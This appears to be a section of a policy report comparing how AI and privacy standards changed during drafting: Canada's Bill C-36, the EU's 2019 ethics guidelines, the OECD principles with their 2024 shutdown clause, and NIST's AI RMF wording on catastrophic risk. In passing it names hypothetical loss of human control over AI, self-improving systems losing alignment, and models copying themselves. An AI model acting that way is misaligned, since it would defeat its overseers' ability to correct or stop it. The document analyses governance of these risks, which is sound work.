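The main dispute over Bill C-36 is who would enforce it. The bill would move responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called the bill "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" in his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026). But David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, argued on Law Bytes' *Episode 275* that removing the commissioner's role is unnecessarily risky. The new commission doesn't exist yet, so it has no record by which to judge its independence or its willingness to use the larger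 penalties.

Privacy reform was still among the digital bills before Parliament in late October 2026 (Geist, *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, 2026). Geist, a law professor, has estimated that the new law would not take effect until about 2030, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026). Until then, Canadian companies will follow a text that the CSA's committee approved in 1995.

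The case is evidence against the idea that adoption arguments weaken a standard's protection against privacy harm, including harm to third parties. It provides almost no evidence about severe risks, which neither the code nor the Act was meant to address.

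## The European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2019

In April 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary code for anyone who builds or uses AI. According to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, its members had set out to define "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out, but industry representatives got them deleted (Klöver and Fanta, *No red lines*). A section on the long-term risks of AI also lost most of its content. The group published both its draft and its final text, so we can check part of this account.

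### The Commission's strategy and its experts

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 aimed to increase investment in AI, prepare for its social and economic effects, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework, according to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smuha is a lawyer who coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, which first met in June 2018. The group's job was to write ethics guidelines for companies and other users of AI, and then to advise governments on policy and investment. The same people who set ethical limits on AI therefore also had to work out how Europe could compete in it.

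The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) opens with the argument that people might not use AI if they had no good reason to trust it, and that Europe would then lose much of the economic benefit. An ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI", which would help European companies compete. The group wanted uptake of its guidelines as well as the technology, and promised organisations a way to endorse the guidelines formally.

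Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, who include lobbying associations in industry's share, count 26 members from industry, half the group, and only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the software company SAP in effect had three seats. One belonged to SAP's own AI expert, one to Digitaleurope, a trade association SAP belongs to, and one to the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. By either count, industry had a larger share of the seats than on the Canadian privacy committee, where it held a third.

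The group had to adopt its documents by consensus and would vote only if that failed. Smuha argues that this prevented any one interest from imposing its views on the others. But a consensus rule also makes it easy to keep things out of a text. A ban needs everyone's agreement, and people who disagree about the ban may still accept a vaguer expression of concern. Members, including Metzinger, could have written dissenting opinions but none did, though the first page of the guidelines warns that not every member agrees with every statement.

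### The two published texts

The draft of 18 December 2018 listed five "critical concerns" about AI. It included a notice that members disagreed about how serious these were and wanted the public's views. More than 500 comments arrived before the group presented its final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The five concerns changed as follows:

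| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people, for example by their faces | Unless law or core values clearly justify it, assume that people have not consented | The law must clearly justify it, and any consent it relies on must be meaningful |
| AI that passes for human | People always have to know that they are dealing with a machine | People should always know |
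| Scoring citizens | Governments should "never" do it systematically | Only with a clear justification, and in a proportionate and fair way |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position, with a remark that such weapons could reduce collateral damage | The same support, without the remark |
| Long-term risks | A paragraph on low-probability, high-harm scenarios, with detailed notes on three of them | A shorter paragraph calling for regular assessment, with the scenarios named in a footnote |

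The clearest loss is the sentence on scoring. The December wording would have barred a city from rating its residents' behaviour, while the April wording would have let it argue that better public services justified the ratings. By ANSI's test that is a substantive change, because it turns a prohibition into a conditional permission. The December draft was inconsistent, however, because its section on critical concerns did not repeat the "never". That section described large-scale scoring of people's morals by public authorities as a danger to freedom, "especially" when it breached fundamental rights. The April version of the section extended the warning to private companies.

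Among the other passages on present-day uses, the one on weapons became slightly firmer, while the one on identification gained a stricter legal test but lost the presumption that nobody has consented.

The group also moved the list from the first chapter, where it had appeared alongside the ethical principles in December, to the very end in April, after examples of the good that AI can do. The main body then consisted of four principles, seven requirements and a checklist for putting the requirements into practice. The Commission welcomed the guidelines and expressed support for the seven requirements, none of which rules out a particular use of AI.

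Some parts of the guidelines became more demanding. In December, the accountability paragraph mostly covered compensation, explanations and apologies. By April, accountability included making systems auditable and reporting their negative effects. Several commenters had asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added a rule that if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". It also wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and allow no trade-offs.

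This makes one of Metzinger's complaints too strong. He told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles, but an absolute right to dignity is one. His complaint is fairer if he meant that the document no longer ruled out particular uses of AI. Under the final text, a company decides for itself whether its product makes an acceptable trade-off, whereas a red line would have settled the matter in advance.

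Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) found that the final text kept many of the draft's core elements in a more streamlined framework. That seems right for the principles and requirements, and the draft already had a preliminary checklist. The final text's new guidance on trade-offs helps organisations put systems into ordinary use, so deployment-readiness requirements grew slightly while the treatment of long-term risks shrank.

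### Who removed the red lines

Metzinger says the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. They held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. By his account, the industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document, and the word "non-negotiable" also disappeared. Pachl blamed in particular Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

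The published texts can't confirm this. Neither expression appears in the December draft's section on critical concerns, so if members struck them out, they probably did so in unpublished working versions. All four subjects on Metzinger's list appear in both published texts as concerns rather than prohibitions. His claim that they were once prohibitions, and that industry had them downgraded, rests on participants' accounts.

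This is fairly good testimony, since Metzinger and Pachl were both members of the group and their accounts agree. But both wanted a stricter text, and we don't have industry's version. Bergmann worked for a company, so his role suggests that companies were not uniformly opposed to red lines. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, adds a little support. He was not a member, but he helped Metzinger write some passages towards the end of the process, and the final version left them out. He doesn't say who rejected them or why.

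None of these witnesses reports that anyone opposed the red lines because bans would slow the adoption of AI. Pachl comes closest, with the remark that Bonefeld-Dahl made sure AI came off particularly well in the guidelines. A trade association might want that to help its members sell more AI, but it might also just want fewer restrictions on them.

Metzinger himself made the connection to adoption in an article extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and argued that the idea of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets and that ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". If he is right, the wish for adoption shaped the whole exercise. But this is his interpretation of other people's motives, and the December draft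 contained both the same argument about trust and uptake and the "never" on scoring. The argument could also have supported red lines, since people would presumably trust AI more if governments promised not to rate them with it.

In the same article Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Häggström agreed with that too.

### Why the long-term section shrank

The December draft's section on long-term concerns began from the observation that all existing AI was specialised for particular tasks. Looking further ahead, it gave three examples of developments that might be very unlikely but could do great harm:

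- **Artificial consciousness.** AI systems that have experiences could suffer, perhaps in large numbers.
- **Artificial moral agents.** Systems that make and act on their own moral judgements could make it hard to keep humans responsible for what happens.
- **Self-improving general AI.** A system that designs more powerful successors could lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

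The group recommended keeping such possibilities in mind and investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. It also referred to "black swans", events so rare that nobody may ever have observed one, so their probability cannot be calculated scientifically. This is close to long-tail risk, as the term is used in the cases here. The group asked almost nothing of companies in this section, except in a footnote saying that research on self-improving AI should meet safety conditions.

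A short paragraph and a footnote survived from the section, though Klöver and Fanta write that only the footnote remained. The paragraph still mentions black swans and calls for regular assessments because the possible effects are large and the developments uncertain. According to the footnote, some members see general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as examples of long-term risks, while many others think this unrealistic. The group cut the advice to invest in research and the explanation of how each development could cause harm.

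There is better evidence about the reasons for this change than about the red lines, and it doesn't suggest that industry was responsible. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Neither represented a company, although Klöver and Fanta note that Floridi had recently been willing to join an ethics board at Google. Smuha reports that no subject caused more discussion than general AI and artificial moral agents, which members argued about until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they couldn't agree on whether these two belonged among them, and the disagreement often wasn't between industry and the other members.

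The public was divided as well. Smuha describes the comments on general AI as the most blatant example of conflicting views. *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* was submitted to the consultation by Avin and Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

The coordinator and the critics largely agree that the section shrank because many people found its scenarios implausible. The draft published four months before the final text supports them, since it described the section as "highly controversial" among members. Some members may also have thought a document meant to build trust was an awkward place to warn that AI might escape human control, but nobody is on record saying so.

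Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but said they still shouldn't be ignored. That is reasonable if the harm would be large enough, as with the payment system's rare collapse. To justify cutting the section, the sceptics would have needed to show that the scenarios were practically impossible or not yet worth studying, and a footnote calling them unrealistic does neither. The premise that all AI was specialised was also out of date within a few years, once general-purpose language models came into wide use.

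### Ethics washing

Metzinger's best-known charge is that the guidelines were an example of *ethics washing*, by which he means that companies, and sometimes governments, organise debates about ethics to delay or prevent binding laws. The timetable gave his charge some support. In November 2018 the group stopped discussing laws because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the group's later report, and Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter legislation.

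Smuha replies that the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, so objections to their being voluntary should go to the Commission. Smuha adds that many EU laws, such as the data protection rules, already applied to AI, and that the group set up a small legal task force to go through the text after commenters objected that the draft blurred the line between law and ethics. The final version made obeying the law a separate condition of trustworthiness and repeated that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation.

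These replies clear the group of some blame, but they don't address the suspicion that the Commission chose voluntary guidelines to put off a law. Smuha's best argument is that the Commission also asked the same experts whether new laws were needed, which would have been risky if its purpose was to avoid regulation.

The group's second report, published on 26 June 2019, did call on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. It also raised the possibility of compulsory audits, traceability and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, and it urged a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The group had the same balance of interests when it took the "never" out of its guidelines less than three months earlier.

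One explanation is that some companies might accept a ban in law that they would resist in a voluntary code, because a law also binds competitors who could gain an advantage by ignoring the code. Another is that members had settled some of their disagreements by then, or felt freer to propose rules that somebody else would have to write.

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted the day the guidelines came out, reports that stakeholders generally welcomed the guidelines' practical nature. Organisations tested the checklist from June to December 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020. It remained a self-assessment organised around the seven requirements, so a company could complete it honestly and still sell a product that Metzinger's list would have ruled out.

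### From the White Paper to the AI Act

In February 2020 the Commission set out its plans for legislation in the White Paper on AI, where it blamed lack of trust for holding back uptake. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought its best proposal was to assess AI products before they went on sale. But they objected to limiting this to sectors the Commission considered high-risk, because a harmful product outside those sectors could reach the market unchecked and applications tend to spread between sectors. They also complained that the Commission had purged the document of any real ethical position and had published it without waiting for the group's final results.

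The White Paper did not mention autonomous weapons, even though the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for talks on an international ban. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wondered whether the arms industry had intervened. They offered no evidence, and a simpler explanation is that the EU's mandate leaves defence largely to its member states.

The European Commission describes the group's influence much more favorably, calling its work "central" to the EU's approach and its seven requirements a guide for the coming legislation. The two accounts are compatible, because the White Paper carried over the general requirements, and Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's complaint was about the missing prohibitions.

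Prohibitions came back in the Commission's proposal for an AI Act in April 2021. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans several practices outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. They cover much of Metzinger's list, though with more exceptions than a red line would have:

- **Scoring.** Nobody may score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics if this leads to treatment that is disproportionate or that has nothing to do with where the data came from. A city could not refuse somebody housing because of unpaid library fines, but a bank may still use a customer's repayment record to decide on a loan. The 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, and lawmakers extended the ban to companies.
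- **Facial recognition.** The police may not identify people in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet, as Clearview AI did. It does not ban every use of facial recognition by private companies.
- **AI in disguise.** Companies must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This is a duty to disclose, which is also what the December draft had asked for.
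- **Autonomous weapons.** The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The law is weaker on scoring than the sentence the group deleted, because it allows governments to score people systematically as long as the consequences are fair. It is much stronger on enforcement, because a company that breaks one of the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ignoring a red line in the guidelines would have carried no penalty.

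The group's second report plausibly links the guidelines' red lines to the law, but the Parliament and many campaign groups also wanted bans, and lawmakers might have arrived at a similar list without Metzinger's workshops. Still, the outcome is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the ethics-washing charge. If companies hoped that voluntary guidelines would prevent binding rules, they failed, though the guidelines may have delayed those rules.

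The 2021 proposal contained nothing comparable to the December draft's section on long-term risks. Lawmakers only addressed such risks later, when they added duties for the most capable general-purpose models that cover very large-scale risks, including loss of control over AI. Those duties came out of a debate about models that didn't exist in 2019, and there is no sign that the group's footnote influenced them.

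The case doesn't settle whether adoption arguments changed the red lines. The group weakened its position on government scoring, and two members say that industry removed the red lines, but no record connects either change to adoption or uptake. The treatment of severe and long-tail risks counts against the idea that adoption arguments shift content. The section on those risks shrank, but the best evidence is that it shrank because the experts disagreed about whether the risks were real.

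## The OECD AI Principles and their 2024 revision

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came out six weeks after the EU's ethics guidelines and was the first intergovernmental AI standard. It too argued that people would adopt AI more widely if it was trustworthy. The May 2024 revision kept this argument word for word but added a clause on stopping AI systems that risk causing harm.

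### What governments sign up to

A Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Decision. The OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects adhering governments to "do their best" to implement it. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the AI principles by the time of the revision.

Five of the ten principles are for everyone who develops or operates AI, and cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five are for governments, and cover areas including research funding and retraining workers. Governments promise to promote the first five, but companies don't sign anything, so a country can adhere to the principles even if none of its companies follow them.

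The preamble describes trustworthiness as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI" and includes the aim of making it "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This argument is mainly about adoption. Under the 2019 text, governments should also support an "agile transition" from research to deployment.

### The drafting group and the proposals it left out

In May 2018 an OECD committee decided to set up a group of experts to "scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI", so adoption was part of the group's task from the start. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris (twice), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. The committee turned the group's work into a draft Recommendation and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

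The OECD lists 55 members of its group, 33 of them from the delegations of governments and the European Commission. Its business advisory committee had four seats, and its trade union and civil society committees had two each. Most of the others were invited experts, some from DeepMind and OpenAI. Companies had a much smaller share of the seats than in the EU's group.

Some members wanted more than the principles ended up containing. One was Marc Rotenberg, then head of EPIC, the privacy group that had supported strong privacy rules in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, Rotenberg (2018) called for "red lines", including a ban on governments giving each citizen a single score. He also wanted operators to terminate AI systems that humans could no longer control. Both ideas came from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial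 Intelligence* (2018), written by civil society groups. Under the guidelines, an organisation should also abandon a project if an assessment reveals substantial risks.

TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the trade union committee's account of the group's first meeting, calls for humans to stay in command of AI and for compulsory simulations when testing it.

The 2019 principles don't ban scoring, impose a duty to terminate a system or require testing, and there is little evidence about why. Rotenberg made his requests at a different OECD meeting, so they aren't evidence that the drafting group debated and rejected these measures, although EPIC (2019) reports that the OECD's civil society council had promoted the Universal Guidelines. The OECD's summary of the group's deliberations describes what the group produced, such as a shared definition of an AI system, but not what it rejected.

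Adoption may have been a reason, but so may the need for wording that dozens of governments could accept. EPIC does not seem to have seen the result as a defeat. On the day ministers adopted the principles, EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) said civil society had played "a key role" in developing them.

### The two texts compared

The 2024 revision changed the principles on safety and accountability most, and added provisions on false information:

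| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety | Systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse | The same, with security risks added |
| Stopping a system | No requirement | Mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission it |
| Misuse | Only within the basic safety rule | Also safeguards against misuse and use outside the intended purpose |
| Traceability | Keep track of data, processes and decisions | The same, moved from safety to accountability |
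| Risk management | Continuous, covering privacy, digital security, safety and bias | The same, moved to accountability, with "harmful" bias, human rights, labour rights and intellectual property |
| Suppliers and users | Not mentioned | Co-operate with them on risks, "as appropriate" |
| False information | Not mentioned | Address it where AI amplifies it, and protect information integrity "where technically feasible" |
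| Explaining a decision | Give people plain information about its factors and logic so that they can challenge it | Give plain information "where feasible and useful", and separately give people information that lets them challenge it |

The accountability principle grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, but much of the added text came from the safety principle. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, counts three new provisions in the principles for AI developers and operators. Both provisions on false information also require respect for freedom of expression.

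Two of the changes may have weakened protection for people affected by AI. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI systems that cannot do what their makers promise, cites criticism from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which Rotenberg founded. The center argued that the revision weakened the language on contesting decisions and algorithmic bias.

The complaint that the revision made decisions harder to contest seems right. Under the 2019 text, a job applicant rejected by an AI system should have been able to challenge the decision using an explanation of its logic. Now the employer can say that an explanation wasn't feasible, and the clause on challenges no longer specifies what information the applicant should get. The OECD describes this change as a clarification. Modern AI models are hard to explain, so the drafters may have had technical limits in mind.

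The complaint about bias is weaker. The OECD said it aimed to target bias that causes unfairness or discrimination, or reinforces stereotypes. The Universal Guidelines make a similar distinction. They accept that all automated systems reflect some bias, but object to unfair decisions.

The revision expanded the safety requirements and made the advice to governments more favourable to deployment. Under the revised Principles, governments should use "outcome-based approaches that provide flexibility" and make their rules work with those of other countries.

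### The clause on stopping AI systems

The new clause applies to AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that such systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". This is a new requirement and therefore a substantive change by ANSI's test, but it has several qualifiers:

- **"As appropriate"** lets somebody decide that a system needs no such mechanism. The clause doesn't specify who decides.
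- **"Undue harm"** implies that some harm is acceptable, without saying how much or to whom.
- **"And/or"** could allow a company to plan only for repairs, even if its system might need to be shut down at once.

The clause also doesn't make anyone responsible for the mechanisms, whereas the clauses on traceability and risk management assign those tasks to "AI actors". If a developer publishes a model that anyone can download and it later turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't decommission the copies on other people's computers. The clause could mean that the developer should not have published the model, or that a shutdown mechanism wasn't "appropriate" in this case.

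The OECD's descriptions of the clause make it sound firmer than it is. Its announcement of the revision refers to "robust mechanisms and safeguards", but the word "robust" isn't in the clause. The background note published with the principles says that systems can be stopped "by human interaction", a phrase that is also missing from the clause.

The clause is weaker than the duty Rotenberg had asked for in 2018, which was to terminate uncontrollable systems. Under the OECD's clause, it should be possible to shut such a system down, but nobody has to do so.

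### Why the safety text grew

OECD (2024), a report to ministers nine days before they adopted the revision, gives a reason for each main change. It links the new clause to discussions about "humans losing control over AI systems", a major topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This is good evidence that the clause came from concern about a severe risk rather than from a wish to promote adoption.

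The OECD had been discussing such risks before the summit. Participants in a March 2023 workshop agreed that future AI could pose critical risks, possibly existential ones, and that governments should pay attention to them (OECD, 2023). They also thought it crucial to act before the risks escalated, since many would grow as AI became more capable and more widely used.

New AI systems had made these concerns easier to take seriously. When the EU's experts debated general AI in 2019, many thought it was unrealistic to worry about it. By 2024, hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could handle many kinds of task. At the British summit, 28 countries had signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. The OECD report names generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, as a main reason for updating the principles.

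Incidents probably influenced the provisions on false information more than the shutdown clause. In its announcement, the OECD said that AI risks were turning into "real-world harms" and gave disinformation and discrimination as examples. But the report's paragraph proposing the shutdown clause contains no mention of an incident in which an AI system escaped control.

The report also includes a survey of governments. Most of those that answered the question about the main risks of advanced AI named disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, but only seven answered it, compared with 17 for the question about AI's opportunities.

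Governments may also have agreed to the clause easily because it required so little. No company had to install anything, and governments only had to do their best. Some had already accepted a stricter rule, since the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to stop it. But an extra clause in a non-binding text would have required little in 2019 too, so this can explain why governments didn't resist the clause in 2024, but not why they added it then.

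### Has the clause changed anything?

The next formal report on the principles isn't due until May 2029. The 2024 report found progress on all ten, but it came before the new clause and mostly counted government policies. By January 2024 the OECD had a database of 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. The report's examples for the safety principle included Canada's rule that federal agencies must publish an impact assessment before using automated decision systems, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. These may well be good policies, but we can't tell from a count of them whether any AI system became safer.

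Some governments told the OECD that the principles were hard to turn into practical measures because they were so general. One said more work might be needed to assess how well the principles dealt with the most advanced AI systems. According to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025), OECD official Audrey Plonk also said there was a great distance between high-level norms and the technical standards derived from them.

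The principles have had a clearer influence on definitions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, and NIST's AI framework used the OECD's system for classifying AI. Legislators can copy a definition straight into a law, whereas a regulator would have to work out what "undue harm" means before enforcing the shutdown clause.

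The OECD has also tried to make the principles more practical. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a session on a toolkit for putting them into practice, which Costa Rica was leading. The OECD has written guidance for companies on checking for harm throughout the AI supply chain, from data providers to users of the finished system. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, a civil society assessment, welcomes the guidance's emphasis on consulting the people affected, but criticizes it because it doesn't give detailed examples of the wide range of harms AI can cause, or point out that repressive governments might misuse it.

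The best source of information about companies is the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct. The G7 published this voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code is much more specific about severe risks than the OECD's principles. For example, developers who follow it should consider whether their models could copy themselves, be used in cyberattacks, or help people make biological or chemical weapons.

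The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These reports make it easier to compare companies, but they provide little evidence of the shutdown clause's effect. The companies describe their own practices, and those that volunteer may be more careful than the rest. The G7 wrote its code half a year before the OECD added the clause, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies on dangerous capabilities in 2023. To test the clause, one would want to know how quickly a company could shut down a system that customers were using, and when it last tried to do so.

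The OECD's handling of severe risk is weak evidence against the idea that adoption arguments weaken a standard. The OECD kept its adoption argument and added a requirement because of concern about losing control of AI, but the requirement is so vague that it would hardly have discouraged anyone from adopting AI or endorsing the principles. The evidence on third-party harm is inconclusive. The right to an explanation became weaker, but the OECD didn't connect that change to adoption, and the reasons for leaving out the stricter proposals of 2018 are unknown.

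## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2026

More than a year before the OECD added its clause on stopping AI systems, NIST published firmer advice. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, says they should stop developing and deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present. NIST mentioned catastrophic risk in its first outline of the framework, left it out of the next draft, and brought it back after several research groups objected.

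### The mandate and the four functions

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The stated goal of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is to help organisations manage the risks of AI and to promote "trustworthy and responsible development and use of AI systems". Before publishing it, NIST issued a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops.

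Like the Cybersecurity Framework, it has a core of outcomes for organisations to achieve. NIST groups them under four functions:

- **Govern.** Set policies, assign responsibilities and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- **Map.** Work out what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure.** Test the system and keep track of its risks.
- **Manage.** Decide which risks to deal with and how, including whether to go ahead at all.

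Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for tumours in chest scans. It would make an executive responsible for the decision (govern) and consider what happens to patients whose tumours the software misses (map). It would then check how often the software misses tumours in its own patients' scans (measure), decide whether to use it, and make sure staff can switch it off (manage).

The core grew from 44 outcomes in the first draft to 72 in version 1.0, and organisations may choose the ones that suit them. Many of the 72 concern readiness to deploy AI, such as training staff and keeping an inventory of AI systems. Others deal directly with safety, such as demonstrating that a system is safe before deploying it and that it can fail safely.

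### The arguments about trust and use

NIST made arguments about the adoption of both its framework and AI itself. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), published that December, promised guidance that would be "broadly adoptable", meaning that many organisations could follow it. The first full draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), published on 17 March, focused more on adoption of the technology and described reducing risks as essential to "the acceptance and widespread use of AI technologies".

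NIST dropped that phrase from the second draft, published under the same title on 18 August. It now described reducing risks as essential to developing trustworthy systems and to "their appropriate and responsible use". But it also added "pro-innovation" to the list of qualities it wanted the framework to have.

Avanade, an IT consultancy that annotated both drafts, helped correct NIST's argument about trust. In August NIST had written that cultivating trust by managing risks would help preserve civil liberties and enhance safety. Avanade objected that "it's the other way around". In version 1.0, managing risks makes AI more trustworthy, which cultivates public trust. This order is better because good advertising can also lead people to trust a dangerous product.

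When NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, it still said the framework was meant to cultivate trust in AI and promote innovation "while mitigating risk". Some argument about adoption or innovation therefore appeared at every stage, and it was probably strongest in March 2022.

### How the wording on catastrophic risk changed

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Stopping a system |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, December 2021 | Consider rare, severe effects in aggregate, and the alignment of advanced AI | A possible result of weighing costs, benefits and risks |
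| First draft, March 2022 | Not mentioned | If risks are unacceptable, ask whether the system should exist "at all" |
| Second draft, August 2022 | One of three examples of the highest risk | Development and deployment "should cease" until the risks are sufficiently mitigated |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 | One of three examples of unacceptable risk | The same, until the risks are sufficiently "managed" |

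Catastrophic risk and the option of stopping development both first appear in the concept paper, but separately. In the opening section, NIST recommended attention to the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems" and to keeping ever more powerful AI aligned, which roughly means that it does what people intend. Several pages later, NIST noted that an organisation might decide to stop developing a system or not to deploy it after comparing its benefits with its costs and risks.

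The March draft did not include the passage on catastrophic risk or the reference to alignment. Its examples of possible harm did include large-scale damage to the financial system or global supply chains. It also described risks with "a low probability in the short term" but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". The wording is unclear, but NIST probably meant unlikely risks that would do a lot of harm.

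In August NIST presented catastrophic risk as a reason to stop for the first time. It wrote that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" when negative impacts are imminent, when severe harms are already occurring, or when "catastrophic risks are present". This was much firmer than the question in the March draft, and a substantive change by ANSI's test. NIST also deleted the confusing sentence about low probabilities rather than clarifying it.

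Version 1.0, published in January, made the August advice firmer by dropping "some" from "some cases" where a system presents the highest risk. But NIST also loosened the advice by replacing "mitigated" with "managed". Under the manage function, an organisation can respond to a risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. A company that bought insurance against a disaster could therefore argue that it had managed the risk and could resume work. That would be a strained reading of a sentence about unacceptable risks, but the August wording would have ruled it out.

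The main text of version 1.0 has no equivalent of the concept paper's advice on aggregate risks from rare events or on aligning advanced AI. It does note that a risk's probability and impact can each be high or low.

### Who asked for the changes

The passage in the concept paper followed requests from at least two groups. In a 2021 response to NIST's request for information, Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked for explicit consideration of catastrophic risks to society. He suggested calculating a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, including those for people outside the organisation. Under this calculation, an unlikely event, such as the payment system's collapse, can be a major risk. CITRIS's *NIST’s AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks* describes a response from University of California, Berkeley, researchers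 that also made recommendations on global catastrophes. NIST said that the concept paper incorporated such responses, but did not say which one led to the passage.

CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* used adoption as a reason to keep the text strong. It predicted that the proposed framework would "reduce harm, encourage adoption, and provide business certainty", and urged NIST not to "water it down". Researchers at CSER, a Cambridge research centre, had also commented on the EU's ethics guidelines.

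Several commenters noticed when NIST dropped the passage in March. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked NIST to restore or adapt it in their *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*. They were particularly worried about general-purpose models, because a flaw in one could cause failures in many industries at once. They also wanted NIST to expand the text on whether to build a system at all, and to give examples of risk thresholds, perhaps based on the draft EU AI Act.

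In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, called catastrophic risk the draft's most important omission. They pointed out that NIST's existing guide to risk assessment already had a category for catastrophic effects. They also warned that organisations might follow the framework "in a box-ticking fashion", especially for unlikely risks, and recommended internal audits. Chaudhari (2022) summarised another comment to the same effect in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*.

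In its August draft, NIST did not restore the passage, but it expanded on the idea of unacceptable risk, as Barrett and colleagues had asked, and named catastrophic risk as a reason to stop. NIST said the draft reflected the feedback it had received. That statement and the timing make the comments the most likely cause, though NIST gave no reason for the sentence on catastrophic risk.

The Berkeley researchers clearly influenced the final text. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) contains several suggestions that NIST took up, sometimes almost word for word:

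| Request, September 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Keep the advice to stop | Kept, with the changes described above |
| Demonstrate safety before deployment, not just for deployed products | Adopted |
| Mention abuse and misuse of models | Adopted |
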